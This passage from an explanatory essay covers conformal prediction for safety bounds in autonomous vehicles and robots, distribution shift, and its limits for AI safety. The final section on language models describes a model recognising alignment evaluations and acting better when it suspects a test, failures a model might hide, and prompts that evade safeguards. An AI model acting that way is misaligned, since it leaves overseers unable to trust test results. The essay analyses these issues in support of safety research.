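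Much of that conservatism comes from the general-purpose inequality behind the formula. A second version in the survey, which suits small values of δ, selects the 982nd of 1,000 scores. An exact calculation is less conservative still for small samples. The largest of K scores covers less than 95% of new cases only if all K scores fall within the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ᴷ. For K = 100 this is 0.6%, below the allowed 1%, so the largest score is a valid bound, as it is for any K of at least 90.

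Lindemann and Deshmukh use the marginal guarantee throughout their survey but note that all their algorithms can be adapted to the calibration-conditional one. Ideally, the only randomness would be in the new case, but the calibration-conditional guarantee still depends on the calibration data, a dependence they call "unavoidable with statistical techniques".

### Proving everything except perception

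The group at the University of Florida and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) limits the statistical part of the argument to the component that needs it. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe a machine by three equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ, uₖ = h(yₖ).

Here x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and u is the control command. The perception network estimates some function g of the state, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, and its output y contains an error v. The engineer knows the equations of motion f and the controller h. Only v is unknown, because it depends on cameras, lighting and the network.

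The method first uses conformal prediction to bound v over a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. It then treats this perception bound as a hard limit and computes every state the machine could reach from any allowed starting point. Whenever the bound holds, the real machine must stay within these states. The second step adds no further chance of failure, so the machine stays within them with probability at least 1 − δ.

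The same paper also criticizes Lindemann's 2023 planning work, which it cites as a purely statistical way to solve the problem. It argues that the resulting sets "would inevitably be conservative" because they ignore the equations of motion. Lindemann himself criticizes worst-case verification for being conservative. The paper's objection is weaker against his planners, which use the robot's own equations, than against a purely statistical prediction of where the robot will go.

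A loose perception bound can spoil the second step, because the reachable sets grow with every time step. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into M regions and calibrate a separate bound for each. For example, a camera image may be blurred at high speed and sharp at low speed, and a single bound would have to allow for the worst blur even at low speed. In each calibration run, a region's score is the largest perception error while the machine is in that region.

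The regions share δ equally, like the time steps in the earlier planning example, so five regions with δ = 0.05 need at least 99 calibration runs. More regions can fit the error more closely, but each then needs a stricter quantile. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and prioritizes states the machine visits often. One version also gives more weight to early errors, which have longer to accumulate. The weight shrinks by a tenth at each step, so an error at step 10 counts about a third as much as one at the start.

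In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues extend the method to regions with several dimensions and let δ differ between them. They also change the proof step. If the reachable set is large, the machine could be in any of several operating modes, such as cruising or avoiding an obstacle, and the verifier has to follow each possibility as a separate branch. Their algorithm merges branches whose sets overlap, which makes the sets somewhat larger but keeps the computation manageable.

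They test the method on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their version uses a camera-based perception network and a neural network controller. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser scans and a conventional controller. In both, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than those from a method that Matthew Cleaveland, Lindemann and others published in 2024, which uses error bounds that vary by time step.

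The hybrid's proof step covers every allowed starting point, but its perception bound holds only for starting points drawn from D, the same distribution as in the calibration runs, and those runs must use the same controller. The hybrid also needs equations for everything outside perception, which exist for a racing car but not for a pedestrian. Splitting a failure probability of one in a billion equally among five regions would require about five billion calibration runs.

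## Whether the guarantee survives deployment, and its use for wider AI safety

Every guarantee described so far depends on exchangeability, which deployment tends to break. Lindemann and Deshmukh warn that simulators differ from real streets and that a deployed system may encounter different traffic or weather. Lindemann also acknowledges that calibration data may be poorly curated. An archive of crossings filmed outside offices at noon contains few children, so a bound computed from it mostly describes office workers.

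Coverage can fall a long way even if nobody changes their behaviour. The car whose circle contains the pedestrian every time in clear weather and half the time in fog had 95% coverage when a tenth of crossings were foggy. If the manufacturer sells the car in a region where half the crossings are foggy, coverage drops to 75%.

When only the mix of inputs changes, as here, weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee. It weights each calibration case by how much more common that kind of case is in use than in the archive. A foggy crossing gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a clear one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the engineer takes the quantile of the weighted list. The method assumes that pedestrians in fog move the same way in both regions and that the engineer knows the weights, which are easy to find for a yes-or-no condition like fog but hard to find for a camera image. Lindemann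 and his colleagues warn in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) that estimating the weights can degrade coverage.

### Assuming that the shift is small

Robust conformal prediction also allows behaviour to change, provided that the shift is no larger than a number ε. One way to measure the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The event that matters here is that the score stays within C. If it has probability 1 − δ + ε under the calibration conditions, it has probability at least 1 − δ in use. The engineer therefore raises the quantile level from 1 − δ to roughly 1 − δ + ε. The survey's formula covers a whole family of distance measures. For total variation it reduces to

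(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε),

where the first factor is the usual correction for a small sample.

Lindemann and Deshmukh test this on the F-16 monitors. They shift the aircraft's mean starting altitude by 2 feet and its mean speed by 1 foot per second, estimate ε at 0.129 and set δ to 0.2. The ordinary accurate monitor misses its 80% target, while the robust one meets it. Under total variation, the level rises from 0.8 to about 0.93, so with 700 calibration flights, C would be the 652nd smallest score instead of the 561st.

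With δ = 0.05, the same shift leaves no useful bound, because 0.95 + 0.129 is more than 1 and the method returns C = ∞. A better formula would not help, as a simple example shows. Suppose a pedestrian slips on ice in one of every ten January crossings, the July archive contains no such crossing, and the other nine are just like July's. The total variation distance is then 0.1. The error for a slipping pedestrian could be any size, so no finite circle computed from the July data can guarantee more than 90% coverage in January.

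The shift ε therefore has to be smaller than the failure probability δ, and the closer the two are, the more data is needed. A finite bound requires K calibration cases, where K + 1 ≥ 1/(δ − ε). For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, that means at least 99 cases, compared with 19 when there is no shift. For a failure probability of one in a billion, ε would also have to be below one in a billion, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

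It is also unclear where ε should come from. The true shift may be larger than an estimate such as 0.129, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating ε takes data from the deployed system, usually far more than the 19 runs that would be enough to calibrate on it directly. The robust method makes most sense when the engineer can limit the shift in some other way, such as from a known tolerance in the sensors.

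Total variation distance can be large even when every error changes only slightly. If all errors were exactly 1 metre in the simulator and are exactly 1.01 metres on the road, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, although adding a centimetre to the circle's radius would be enough to cover the new errors. Lindemann and Deshmukh point to later versions based on the Lévy–Prokhorov metric, which can allow for a small change in every case as well as a large change in a few.

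### Adjusting the bound during use

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the distribution changes. The machine computes a new bound at each step from the errors it has seen so far, using a working failure probability δₜ in place of the fixed δ. It then updates that value:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a failure lowers δₜ by 0.0095, which makes the next bound more cautious. A success raises δₜ by 0.0005. One failure therefore cancels 19 successes, which matches a 5% failure rate.

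Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of failures − Tδ = (δ₁ − δₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T.

Once δₜ reaches zero or less, the region covers everything and cannot fail, so δₜ never drops much below zero. If δₜ starts at 0.05, the right-hand side stays below 6, so the bound can fail at most 55 times in 1,000 steps, even if an opponent picks the errors.

This guarantee is of limited use to a planner. After six failures in a row, the region covers the whole city and the car has no permissible path. A larger γ makes the method react sooner, but at γ = 0.05 two failures make the region unlimited. The guarantee is also an average over time, so the 5% of failures it allows could all happen at school crossings. Lindemann and Deshmukh describe it as weaker and asymptotic, meaning that the failure rate approaches the target only in the long run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add that adaptive methods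 generally do not give controllers a probabilistic guarantee.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that the update is the same for a near miss and a catastrophe, which they call "severity-blindness". In their version, a failed bound counts as 1 + βc instead of 1, where c is the cost of breaking the safety requirement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the engineer chooses β. With β = 4 and a cost of 0.5, the failure counts as 3, and δₜ drops by 0.0295 instead of 0.0095. They prove limits on both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost, and report lower values of both than the standard method in all their experiments. But the machine still reacts only after the damage, which is reasonable when a robot drifts out of its lane but a poor approach when a car could hit somebody.

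### Shifts that the controller causes

A controller that acts on the bound can also change how people behave, and so change the data. If cars start to leave 3.2 metres around every pedestrian, people may learn that cars give way and step out more boldly. The old prediction errors then no longer reflect how people move. The engineer can recalibrate, but the new bound changes how the cars drive, and people may adjust again.

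Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study this loop in machines whose equations of motion are partly unknown. Their controllers use control barrier functions (CBFs), which measure how far the machine is from the edge of its safe region and limit how fast it may approach that edge. The controllers rely on an approximate model, so they leave a margin r for its error. Conformal prediction seems suited to choosing r, but the calibration runs come from an earlier controller.

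They give a small example in which this goes wrong. A machine at position x must keep x at or above 0. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, the control command, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction backwards. Suppose the calibration runs start evenly spread between 0 and 1, last one unit of time and always use u = −1. That command moves x away from 0, so every run is safe. The model's error is still large, with a 95% bound of about 6.3.

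The new controller uses 6.3 as its margin. At the edge of the safe region, the model's predicted motion must be inward at a rate of at least 6.3, so the controller chooses u ≥ 6.3. The machine instead moves outward at that rate or faster, and the model's error is now at least 12.6, twice the bound. If the rule lets the machine approach the edge at a rate of at most x, every run that starts between 0 and 1 leaves the safe region within 0.14 units of time. An engineer would soon notice reversed steering, but the example shows that safe calibration runs and a correctly computed bound can still lead to a controller that always fails.

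The proposed repair is to change the controller in small steps. After each change, the engineers collect new runs and recalibrate. Before the next change, they work out how much the model's error could grow as a result, and add that allowance to the bound. The allowance depends on the new margin, which in turn depends on the allowance, so they solve for both together. As a simplified illustration, suppose the current margin is 1.0, the calibrated error bound is 1.2, and the error can grow by at most half of any change in the margin. The new margin r must satisfy

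r = 1.2 + 0.5(r − 1.0),

which gives r = 1.4. If the error could grow as fast as the margin, the equation would have no solution.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee carries over from one update to the next, and they believe theirs is the first such result for these controllers. The guarantee requires fresh calibration runs after every update and a limit on how strongly the real system responds to a new controller. Needing this limit removes part of the method's original appeal, which was to avoid modelling the unknown parts of the system. Engineers can sometimes derive such a limit for a machine from physics, but it would be much harder to justify for pedestrians who learn from the car's behaviour.

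### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

Lindemann has taken this work to the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, whose audience is mainly concerned with advanced AI. In the abstract of his talk, he promises robust methods for cases where "the deployed system is different from the system during design time". His talk came after the 14 May seminar that Lummis (2026) announced in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, since registration for his talk was still open on 25 May 2026. The speaker on 14 May, Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois, took nearly the opposite position. In his abstract, Singh complains that people dismiss formal verification as too rigid, complex or unscalable for frontier AI and turn to less rigorous alternatives.

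Lindemann has also received a grant under a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning-enabled systems, which Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, co-funded. He believes that statistical tools can help engineers integrate foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, into autonomous systems. These claims are about engineering, and the applications listed in the seminar abstract are driving, transportation and robotics. Any extension to the control of highly capable AI is other people's inference.

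In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the programme behind the seminars. They ask for a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. On the Manifund funding page *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, the seminar organisers contrast such auditable guarantees with relying only on empirical testing.

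Lindemann's planners have rough counterparts to the specification, world model and verifier. The specification is a temporal logic formula. The robot's equations of motion serve as a world model for the robot, and the calibration data stand in for a model of everyone else. The quantile calculation performs part of the verification. An auditor could repeat it in seconds, but couldn't learn from it whether the recorded crossings resemble the streets where the car will drive. Calibration data also can't be used to answer questions about situations that nobody has recorded, whereas a good world model can.

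Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. The human body, for instance, is far too complex to model well enough to prove that an AI system will not harm people. Lindemann's methods avoid some of this difficulty because they need no theory of how pedestrians decide where to walk. They instead need representative samples, which do not exist for an unprecedented catastrophe.

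One answer from within the programme is to seek guarantees only for particular fields. Nora Ammann's talk *Safeguarded AI* describes a $70 million research programme to build AI systems with quantitative guarantees for tasks such as balancing a power grid or designing clinical trials. A grid operator, for example, could use conformal prediction to bound the error in its demand forecasts, based on years of past forecasts and actual demand. It could then use the grid's equations to prove that the grid stays stable for any error within the bound. The Florida and RPI group already combines a statistical bound with a proof in this way for perception errors. A heatwave worse than any on record would be a distribution shift, and the operator would face the same choice of repairs as the car manufacturer.

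### Language models

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto have already applied conformal prediction to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence value and deletes those below a threshold. The score for a calibration question is the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. The usual quantile of these scores then gives a threshold at which a new answer has the chosen probability of containing no false claims. They reached probabilities of 80 to 90% while keeping most of the original text. Deleting the whole answer also counts as a success, so a poor model can satisfy the guarantee with empty answers, just as a poor predictor can satisfy it with a circle too large to be useful.

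*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, describes a robot planner that is closer to Lindemann's own field. A language model proposes several possible next actions, and conformal prediction discards the implausible ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person for help. Conformal methods can also use a model's internal activity. Nicola Paoletti of King's College London included "latent monitoring of LLMs" in the University of Oxford talk *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*.

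People can check the scores used in these applications, such as whether a claim is true or whether a robot picked up the right bowl. Safety is much harder to score. Whether an explanation of a chemical reaction is harmful depends on who asked for it and what that person does next, and the harm may come months later and go unrecorded. Developers could use a second model as a judge, but the guarantee would then apply to the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses some kind of harm both in the calibration data and in use, measured coverage won't reveal the problem.

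Users also change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and some search for prompts that get past its safeguards. A calibration set of ordinary questions is not exchangeable with those prompts.

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A pedestrian predictor cannot tell a crossing recorded for calibration from one in deployment, but a capable language model can look for signs of a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour, or how often it arises in ordinary use. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, its calibration scores will be too low, as they are when a predictor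 is calibrated on its own training data.

None of the repairs for distribution shift handles this well. Weighting the prompts doesn't help, because the model's response to the same prompt has changed. The robust method needs a limit on the difference between tested and untested behaviour, and measuring that difference requires examples in which the model does not suspect a test. The adaptive method needs somebody to notice each failure, so it will miss any that the model hides.

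Developers could instead calibrate on a random sample of real conversations, scored after they take place. The model would have no sign of which conversations would be scored, and exchangeability would be a reasonable assumption while the users and the model stayed the same. To guarantee a failure probability of 0.1%, developers would need 999 scored conversations. But they would have to deploy the model before they had the guarantee, and a new version would need a new sample.
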